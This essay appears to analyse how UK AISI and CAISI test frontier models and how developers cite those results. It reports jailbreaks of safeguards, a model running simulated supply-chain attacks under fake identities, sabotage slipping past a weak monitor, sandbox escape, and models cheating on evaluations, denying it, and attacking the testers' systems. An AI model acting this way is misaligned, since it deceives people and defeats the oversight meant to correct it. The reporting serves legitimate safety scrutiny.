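In a few cases, UK AISI judged safeguards it had helped to improve. The most favorable judgment appeared in September 2025, when OpenAI wrote that the institute considered the full set of biological safeguards "substantially strengthened" during the collaboration. By the end, universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI gave no figures for the effort needed before and after the repairs, and UK AISI was assessing the success of a project in which it had taken part.

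The testing of GPT-5 is better evidence that the institute would report failure. GPT-5 used the same monitors as ChatGPT Agent, so OpenAI did not test them again itself. UK AISI's Safeguards team had inside access to those monitors and found the attack that got past every layer. The same team worked with Anthropic on the poisoning study, as Anthropic noted when announcing it, so working closely with developers evidently did not stop its members from looking for faults. But the purpose of the collaboration was to find faults, and telling OpenAI about one privately was much less likely to damage the relationship than publishing it against the company's wishes.

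In April 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping hackers. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final version worked. OpenAI launched the model without that confirmation. This case is only partly relevant to the conflict, because OpenAI did not say that the institute had helped design these safeguards, though they used the same two-stage arrangement of classifier and monitor as the biological safeguards it had helped strengthen.

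UK AISI's general findings have also remained critical. It reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested, which must include those it had helped to improve. In February 2026 it published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against what it called "the best defended systems". It has also found that, for some kinds of malicious request, jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. That suggests real progress by developers, but it can't show how much came from joint testing.

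Anthropic itself reported that a later version of its Constitutional Classifiers had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it had tested, and that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak. Confirmation by an institute would make these claims more credible, but less so if the staff who confirmed them had also helped to improve the system.

The conflict of interest is milder than it would be for a regulator, because UK AISI can report that a safeguard has become stronger without saying that it is strong enough. If a government required an institute's approval before a model's release, staff who had spent months improving a safeguard would have to decide whether their own work was good enough.

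## How developers use institute testing in their own documents

An institute's findings about a new model often become public first in the developer's system card. The developer edits the card, decides where each result appears and can change the text later. Critics therefore say that institutes give a company's safety claims more credibility than the test results justify. Kalkar and colleagues make a similar criticism of outside evaluators in general, arguing that developers largely dictate even how others interpret the results.

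Developers can sometimes legitimately use institute testing to validate their models. The AI Security Institute lists verifying companies' claims among the purposes of independent testing and thinks such testing supports public confidence. Criticizing a developer for using tests this way is therefore fair only if it cites an institute for something the tests didn't show, or hides or plays down results that count against the model.

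### A sample of system cards

The table covers eight system cards published between July 2025 and November 2026, five by OpenAI and three by Anthropic. It includes the latest flagship card from each company: OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). "Unknown" means the evidence gathered here doesn't settle the point.

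| System card | Institute named | Findings, or only the fact of testing | Unfavorable result | Who wrote the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI, 2025) | Yes | Findings | Seven universal attacks | Unknown |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | Yes | Findings | Attack that got past every layer of safeguards | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026) | Yes | Findings | Universal jailbreak developed in six hours | Unknown |
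| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Yes | Findings | Simulated attacks on outside software projects | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI, 2026) | Yes, according to a reviewer | Findings | Misaligned behavior | Unknown |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | Yes, according to a reviewer | Findings | Sabotage that a weak monitor rarely distinguished from normal work | Unknown |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
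| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Total** | **6 of 8** | **6 with findings** | **6 of 8** | **None identified** |

All six cards known to mention an institute contain an unfavorable result. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that developers mention institutes only to advertise good results.

The sample has serious limits. It contains no cards from Google DeepMind or xAI, and it omits some OpenAI cards from the same period, such as the one for GPT-5.6 Sol. All six unfavorable results came from UK AISI, so the sample provides little evidence about how developers use CAISI's work.

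Two entries rely on reviewers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, used the heading "Misaligned!" for UK AISI's findings. Digital Applied (2026) reported that in UK AISI's testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than 60% of sabotage attempts succeeded against a weak monitor, which detected them at a rate close to chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, listed a report by METR, a non-profit evaluator, for the newest Anthropic card, but this doesn't settle whether a government institute also contributed.

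Six out of eight is probably higher than the share among system cards in general, because cards with striking findings attract more attention. The count also excludes any bad results that developers left out.

### A reported weakness in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in detail how UK AISI tested whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on. The institute placed Astra in a simulated cybersecurity exam in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generated the response to each of Astra's actions, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

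According to the card, one of UK AISI's key findings was that "Astra performed a range of malicious actions including conducting supply chain attacks". Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers. To build trust, it made useful contributions to a project before submitting malicious code. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

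The test suggests that Astra is capable of this behavior and that clearer instructions made it much rarer. The 12% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because UK AISI chose a situation likely to provoke the behavior. Astra also often considered that it might be in a simulation. UK AISI noted that the test would be much weaker evidence about the real world if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed it was in a simulation. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their limits.

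UK AISI also reported that Astra never sabotaged AI safety research in a test of whether it would do so unprompted. This result is hard to interpret because the card doesn't give the number of runs. If there was no sabotage in 500 runs, the true rate is probably below 0.6%, at 95% confidence, but with only 20 runs it could be as high as 14%.

OpenAI attributed the findings to UK AISI but didn't say who wrote the summary. Parts of it suggest that the institute at least supplied or checked the wording. For example, it includes the caveat that UK AISI "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model", which protects the institute more than the company.

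In the card's opening overview, however, OpenAI cites its own tests to say that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope, and doesn't mention UK AISI or the simulated supply-chain attacks. OpenAI does acknowledge there that Astra is harder to monitor, which fits another of the institute's findings. When UK AISI told Astra to follow a rule about what it wrote in its chain of thought, Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control over its written reasoning could more easily hide its plans from a monitor.

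OpenAI therefore disclosed UK AISI's most serious result but left it out of the part of the card most people are likely to read. In the passages on the institute's findings, OpenAI also doesn't say whether it changed the model or its safeguards in response.

### Mentions of testing without results

In the same overview, OpenAI supported its claim that Astra resists jailbreaks partly by citing "our program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". This implies that outsiders attacked the model and that OpenAI fixed some weaknesses. In that sentence, OpenAI doesn't say who the outsiders were, how long they had, which version they attacked or what they found.

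Later in the card, OpenAI said that four private organizations had done dedicated jailbreak testing and found no attack that met OpenAI's severity criteria. "External" testing therefore does not always mean government testing. The result is also weaker than finding no attacks at all, because OpenAI set the criteria.

Anthropic came closer to using an outside tester to validate its conclusions in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It wrote in the summary that the model remained well below Anthropic's human engineers at automated AI research, and that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". METR is not a government institute, but a developer could use an institute's name in the same way. Readers learn from this wording that METR's results fitted Anthropic's view, but not how strongly they supported it. A short test that didn't find high ability would also be consistent with Anthropic's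 conclusion.

In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that an unnamed partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The rating may be right, but readers can't find out whether the partner agreed. The partner was probably not UK AISI, since ITPro reported that Anthropic had for the first time left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

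Anthropic also published its own finding that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI could not check that improvement before release because it had no access to the model.

### UK AISI's warnings about its own tests

UK AISI has warned against treating its tests as approval. In its early account of its methods, the institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It also advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because they don't reflect how people use models.

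The institute's warnings in the Astra card are more specific. It had tested only a small range of undesired behaviors, so it might have missed others. It also had too little time to finish testing Astra as an agent under a monitor, so it measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but not whether Astra would succeed. In the same card, Apollo Research warned that the low rates of misbehavior it measured were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model so often recognized that it was being tested.

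Some of UK AISI's warnings limit what critics can conclude. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the products the public uses. After an incident while testing an Anthropic model, the institute said the test conditions did not reflect commercial use, according to eWeek.

These warnings help only if readers of the developer's claims see them. The Astra card lists the limitations of UK AISI's testing directly below its findings, but someone who reads only a sentence about "external testing" won't see them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions tested, never to a developer or brand as a whole. A company that followed this rule would have to name the version tested whenever it cited an institute.

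### Launch announcements, lobbying and corrections

Developers have relied on their own tests for the main alignment claims in their launch announcements, which reach far more people than system cards. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra called it "our most aligned model" and cited a new test of whether a model would exceed its limits when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Anthropic likewise used its own automated assessment to describe misaligned behavior in Mythos 5 as low.

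OpenAI's 0% and UK AISI's 12% can both be correct, because OpenAI's test used a planted target that the model was not supposed to attack, while UK AISI's offered apparent access to the whole internet. But OpenAI promoted its 0% in the announcement and reported the 12% only in a late section of a long technical document. This is almost the opposite of using an institute to validate a model, although it also makes the model look safer. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

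The clearest example of a developer using institute testing as validation is from September 2025, when OpenAI reported that UK AISI thought the company's biological safeguards had become much stronger. The institute's own statement gave no findings, so readers had only OpenAI's account of the institute's judgment.

There is less evidence about how developers use institute testing in lobbying and sales. No example has emerged of a developer using a particular institute result to win a customer. But testing could become much more commercially valuable to developers if the US federal government let it replace their duties under state laws.

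There also appears to be no public case of an institute correcting a developer's account of its results. The closest is a second figure for Astra, which *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 29 September 2026. It is more than twice the 12% in OpenAI's card. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 12% comes from 60 of 499 runs and has a statistical uncertainty of only about 3 percentage points either way. The two figures probably come from different test conditions or ways of counting. UK AISI had said in the card that it was running follow-up experiments, so the higher figure doesn't show that OpenAI misreported the first one.

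OpenAI updated the card that same day to cover a new product, but the card's list of changes doesn't include the new figure. A system card's account of an institute's findings can therefore become outdated even while the developer is revising other parts of the card.

### Whether system cards are faster and safer

Developers can argue that system cards are a faster and safer way to publish findings. The dates support the claim about speed. OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 card on 17 November 2026, the day it released the model, and UK AISI published its own cyber report two weeks later, on 1 December. That report also covered GPT-6 Astra, whose card had appeared almost three months earlier. People who start using a model on its release day need information by then.

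A government institute could publish at least a short summary alongside the developer's card if it finished testing before the model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that an outside tester can finish in time. SecureBio, a private biosecurity organization, received access on 26 October and delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before release. It published its findings on 2 December.

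OpenAI kept its full safeguards report for Astra private, as it had done before, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the wording of a jailbreak or the name of a product with an unfixed flaw.

Security is a weaker reason to withhold a tester's conclusions than to withhold details of how to exploit a weakness. For example, SecureBio reported that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio described the problem, the fix and the versions involved without explaining how to exploit the weakness.

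The Astra card also shows that a developer can publish basic facts about a test. OpenAI reported that Apollo Research had three days and a near-final version of the model, but it didn't report how long UK AISI's testing lasted or which version the institute tested.

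## What institutes publish about named models

A system card contains the developer's account of an institute's test. An institute can also publish its own account, which is much more useful to outsiders if it names the model. A hospital choosing between two AI products learns little from a report that an unnamed model is vulnerable to simple attacks.

UK AISI at first withheld the names of the models it tested, but it now regularly publishes results for named models from its partners. CAISI's stand-alone reports, by contrast, are about Chinese companies, and American models appear in them mainly for comparison.

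### From anonymous to named results in the UK

UK AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, without naming the models. According to a summary on its blog, AISI tested leading models' abilities in hacking, chemistry, biology and agent tasks, and how well their safeguards worked. Withholding the names let the institute describe weaknesses without embarrassing a particular company, but it also meant that nobody outside could ask the company responsible to explain them.

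Six months later the institute began naming models. With its American counterpart, it published pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. These first named reports covered companies that had signed agreements with the US institute that August.

Naming did not become the rule at once. In December 2025 the institute published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pooled two years of results from more than 30 systems. Its stated aim was to show trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Some of the trends were steep:

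- Models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024.
- Success on tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.
- People without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus in the lab, compared with people using only the internet.

Pooling may have let the institute use results that it could not have published under a company's name. But many of the charts show only the best score achieved so far, so a model that did worse than its predecessors does not appear in them. Pooling hides even more about safeguards. The institute found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models, but the report's summary names neither. Customers and the weaker model's competitors would want to know which was which.

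Shortly before the trends report, the institute published findings from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The findings covered three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 the institute published an update on how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

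### Named cyber results in 2026

Most of the 2026 results on named models concern hacking. In April, UK AISI reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and soon afterwards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models attempted "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and GPT-5.5 was the second.

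According to gentic.news, Mythos Preview solved 68.6% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks and completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% and completed the range in 2 of 10. A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be chance, so the results do not establish which company's model was better at hacking.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that the institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The new version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Developers change models without renaming them, so a model's name alone does not identify what an institute tested.

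The newest results, published on 1 December 2026, come from a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI explained in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that "The Last Ones" simulates a small, weakly defended company, whereas Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

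| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that solved the range | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed runs | None |
| Median time to solve | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | Not applicable |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate in these conditions is probably above 78%, at 95% confidence. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

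The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before its release and with its cyber safeguards switched off, so OpenAI must have cooperated. The results also support OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability, a judgment it had already announced for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that the institute can find and publish alarming results, but weaker evidence that it would contradict a partner. A high hacking score warns the public, but it also makes the model look capable. Developers have more to lose when a report names their model as having weak safeguards or disobeying instructions. UK AISI has also published some findings of that kind, including reports of misconduct during its own tests in July and August 2026.

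The institute has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other developers' models. Until it does, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or competitors' models would perform similarly.

### What developers may see before publication

Developers usually learn an institute's findings before the public does, but they may not read or approve the institute's report. No public record shows whether Anthropic or OpenAI saw drafts of the 2024 reports, the alignment studies or the 2026 cyber reports, or asked for changes.

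A developer that reviews a draft report might correct a mistake, such as a test run with the wrong safeguards switched on, or ask for milder wording. An institute could add a sentence to each report on who saw the draft and what changed as a result, so that readers can tell corrections from softened wording.

### CAISI's named reports

CAISI has published a report on a new, named Chinese model every few months since September 2025. The table draws on NIST's list of releases and the reports themselves.

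| Model | Developer | Published | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | September 2025 | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Spring 2026 | 73.6% on a software test, against 81.0% to 89.6% for three US models in a later comparison |
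| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3, jointly with UK AISI | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Far behind the best US models at hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | September 2026 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

None of these companies has an announced testing agreement with CAISI. The two reports on American models date from 2024, when the center had a different name and worked under a different administration. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but had published only about five reports on named models, including those two.

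CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 without help from its developer, Z.ai. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Staff downloaded the model and ran it on servers CAISI controlled instead of using Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not have logged their questions or cut them off.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. It also disputed Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 at coding. On a private software test, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Claude Opus 4.6. None of CAISI's published reports contradicts an American partner's claim so directly.

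Some of the results CAISI published favored GLM-5.2. The model scored 97.8% on one mathematics test, slightly above Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. None of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried hijacked it when it worked as an agent. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in a set of ten technical tasks that asked it to develop working attacks. These mixed results make it less likely that CAISI simply set out to discredit the model.

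### The Kimi K3 evaluation

The joint report on Kimi K3 makes the starkest comparison between Chinese and American models. Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let people download it by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July.

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, called an exploit, and earns partial credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

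The other test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with full code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
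| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The exact ExploitBench percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 also completed all of "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best models in earlier tests had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once given initial access. They cautioned that their simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

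The institutes tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, switched off, but tested K3 with its safeguards in place. Those safeguards never stopped K3 from attempting an attack, so the difference probably did little to distort the comparison of abilities.

It matters much more to anyone comparing how dangerous the products are. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards switched on, and the report does not show how much help with hacking those versions would give. An attacker might get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request, but a reader who saw only the figures of 32% and 76% could easily conclude the opposite.

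The institutes also ran fewer tests on K3 than on other models because of how Moonshot AI hosted it. They based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, which made the rating less certain, and they called the whole assessment preliminary. The basic finding is still secure because the gap in ability is so large. If K3 had been able to achieve full code execution on half of such tasks, 41 failures in a row would have been practically impossible.

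How far behind a Chinese model appears also depends on which American models it is compared with. In the GLM-5.2 report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, 36 percentage points behind the best American model. In the joint report, published six days later, it scored 24.4%, 52 points behind the American average. GLM-5.2's own score was slightly higher in the joint report, so the wider gap came mostly from a stronger comparison group.

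### Objections to the DeepSeek report

CAISI's first report on a Chinese developer had the harshest framing. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, said DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It warned that security faults and censorship could endanger consumers, companies that build on the models, and US national security.

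The claim about performance is too broad. CAISI later published DeepSeek's scores beside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, using the methods of the DeepSeek report. DeepSeek V3.1 was well behind OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on most of the cyber and software tests. In other subjects it sometimes did better than one of them:

| Test | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0% | 73.5% | 46.9% |
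| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 54.8% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 79.3% | 86.9% | 78.8% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.6% | 91.9% | 66.7% |

A fairer summary would have been that DeepSeek trailed the best American model in each subject, by a lot in hacking and by less in science.

CAISI similarly called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Yet K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on one of the two hacking tests, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, and beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. The scores were all public, so readers could check CAISI's wording against them, which is harder when a system card summarizes an institute's findings in a few sentences.

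Some of CAISI's measurements are also only loosely related to safety, such as download counts and how often models agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. This is useful to a company that wants a neutral chatbot, but the test covers only one government's views, so it cannot show whether American models favor their own government's positions.

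Comparisons of safeguards have another problem. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested American models with the filters ordinary users encounter, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might add to its online service. CAISI acknowledged that testing that service might give different results, especially on safeguards. The comparison fairly reflects what an attacker who downloads the model would face, but may be unfair to Z.ai's online service.

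CAISI took other steps in that report to treat the Chinese developer fairly. It used the settings that Z.ai recommended, including a special prompt without which the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's results to check that it was running the model correctly. These precautions address the suspicion that CAISI deliberately handicapped the model, but not the complaints about wording and choice of topics.

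### Other institutes and the international network

Japan's institute also publishes results for named models. On 30 October 2026 it released a detailed report that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Like CAISI's reports, the report covered a Chinese model that anyone could download.

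The institutes' international network concentrates on testing methods. In July 2025 its members published a joint exercise on how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Its meetings in 2026 covered best practice and unresolved questions in measurement. Naming the models matters less in this work, because its purpose is to find out whether different teams can test a model reliably.

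### Why CAISI reports mostly on Chinese models

The simplest explanation is that institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and publish whatever it found, whereas an American company might allow an early test only if the results stayed private. UK AISI and Japan's institute have also published on Chinese open-weight models, which suggests that availability matters.

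But availability explains only part of the pattern. The institutes published their K3 results before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for making the model downloadable, so they did not need open weights to produce a report. CAISI also tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and used its scores in the Kimi K2 Thinking report, but NIST lists no separate report on it. Once a closed American model is on sale, CAISI can test the public version, and its GLM-5.2 report already includes scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

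Government policy explains CAISI's choice of companies and its tests for censorship. According to NIST, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan tasked CAISI with collaborating with leading American developers. The plan also directs CAISI to study Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they follow the Communist Party's positions. An institute concerned only with dangerous abilities would have had little reason to test for censorship.

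Fear of losing access could produce the same pattern. Z.ai gives CAISI no early models, so CAISI has no access to lose by criticizing it, but OpenAI or Anthropic could respond to a harsh report by refusing future tests. CAISI also needs those companies' help to report on Chinese models. When it compared abilities in the GLM-5.2 report, it ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without their system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Without that access, the American models might refuse some tasks and score lower, making the Chinese models look closer to the frontier.

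Fear of losing access is probably not the complete explanation, because UK AISI depends on the same companies and has still published named and sometimes unfavorable results about their models. The US government had not announced an agreement with Meta by May 2026, so CAISI had less access to lose by criticizing it. Yet NIST's list appears to contain no stand-alone report on a Meta model. This fits a policy of publishing on Chinese companies better than a habit of not criticizing partners, although CAISI may have hoped to sign an agreement with Meta later.

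Policy is therefore the best-supported explanation, and the availability of open weights makes that policy easy to carry out. Fear of losing access may add to the imbalance, but the published reports cannot show by how much. The June 2026 order on early access to models and CAISI's later silence make the American record even harder to interpret, because officials above CAISI also affect what it publishes.

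American developers benefit from the imbalance whatever its cause. On 29 September 2026, twelve days after CAISI published its GLM-5.3 report, Anthropic cited that report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post on the same model. The post reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The post may be entirely accurate, but Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own and could cite a government report on the competitor. Z.ai had no recent stand-alone CAISI report on Claude to cite in return.

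CAISI also tells the public least about the models that its own tests show to be most capable. In the K3 evaluation, the American models achieved full code execution on 20 of 41 tasks, and the Chinese models on none. The report examines whether K3's safeguards would stop an attacker, but not whether the American models' safeguards would.

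## Cases in which an institute reported against a developer it works with

The clearest cases of an institute reporting against a developer it works with are British, because CAISI has published little about its American partners' models. Between July and October 2026, UK AISI published four unfavorable reports on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The reports differ in how critical the institute was willing to be.

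### A scale of public disagreement

An institute can go against a developer in public in four ways, listed here from mildest to most serious:

- **Reporting a weakness:** It publishes a fault in a named model, such as a tendency to break rules.
- **Contradicting a claim:** It publishes results that conflict with what the developer has told the public about the model.
- **Criticizing conduct:** It says that the company itself acted badly, for example by testing a model too little.
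- **Advising against a release:** It says that the company should delay or cancel a launch.

A developer can respond to a reported weakness by fixing it and thanking the testers, but a charge of irresponsibility or a warning not to launch is harder to answer. An institute that feared losing access would therefore probably go no further than reporting weaknesses.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | How far the institute went |
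|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Cheating by five OpenAI and Anthropic models | Reported a weakness |
| 4 August | Unauthorized actions on the live internet, mostly by Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Reported a weakness |
| 28 September | Simulated attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Came close to contradicting a claim |
| 23 October | The causes of Mythos 5's behavior, with tests of seven other models | Came close to contradicting a claim |

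### The cheating study of July 2026

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how models behaved in hacking exercises where they had to find a hidden flag in a simulated computer system. Rules set out which systems a model could attack and how. The institute counted a run as cheating if the model broke a rule or took a shortcut outside the exercise, whether or not it showed intent to deceive. Some models searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked the machine they were running on.

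A separate AI model read the record of each run and flagged the cheating. Staff checked this monitor against examples they had found by hand, but it may still have missed some, so the institute treats the results as minimum rates. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gave the rates for each model, based on 475 runs each:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Approximate number |
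|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 37 |

The gap in cheating rates between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is unlikely to be due to chance, but the three OpenAI models are too close together to rank. The institute found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and concluded that the rate depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. That makes the companies responsible for the problem, but the institute didn't say that either had trained its models badly. It noted only that researchers had reported such behavior more than a year earlier, so training it away "may not be easy".

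Constantin wrote that most of the models would not admit to having done anything wrong. The institute's own finding was slightly narrower. When staff asked the models about their actions, the models did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model acknowledged the action but called it allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding of the rules. Even in this study, which was critical of OpenAI's models, the institute had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of whether models reasoned about cheating beforehand, because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

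Neither company appears to have replied publicly. They had little reason to, since the study found the same fault in models from both. METR had also already found that cheating significantly affected its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Hamin and Edelman discussed the problem in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* on CAISI's research blog. UK AISI had its own reason to publish, because undetected cheating would inflate the scores in its other reports. It said that staff read the records by hand before publishing ability scores and that, as far as they knew, they had not missed any cheating.

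One episode in the study was a warning about the institute's own security. Staff had accidentally made an exercise impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute did not name the model in its account. It said it had since strengthened its systems, but a more serious incident began four days after the study appeared.

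### The disclosure of 4 August 2026

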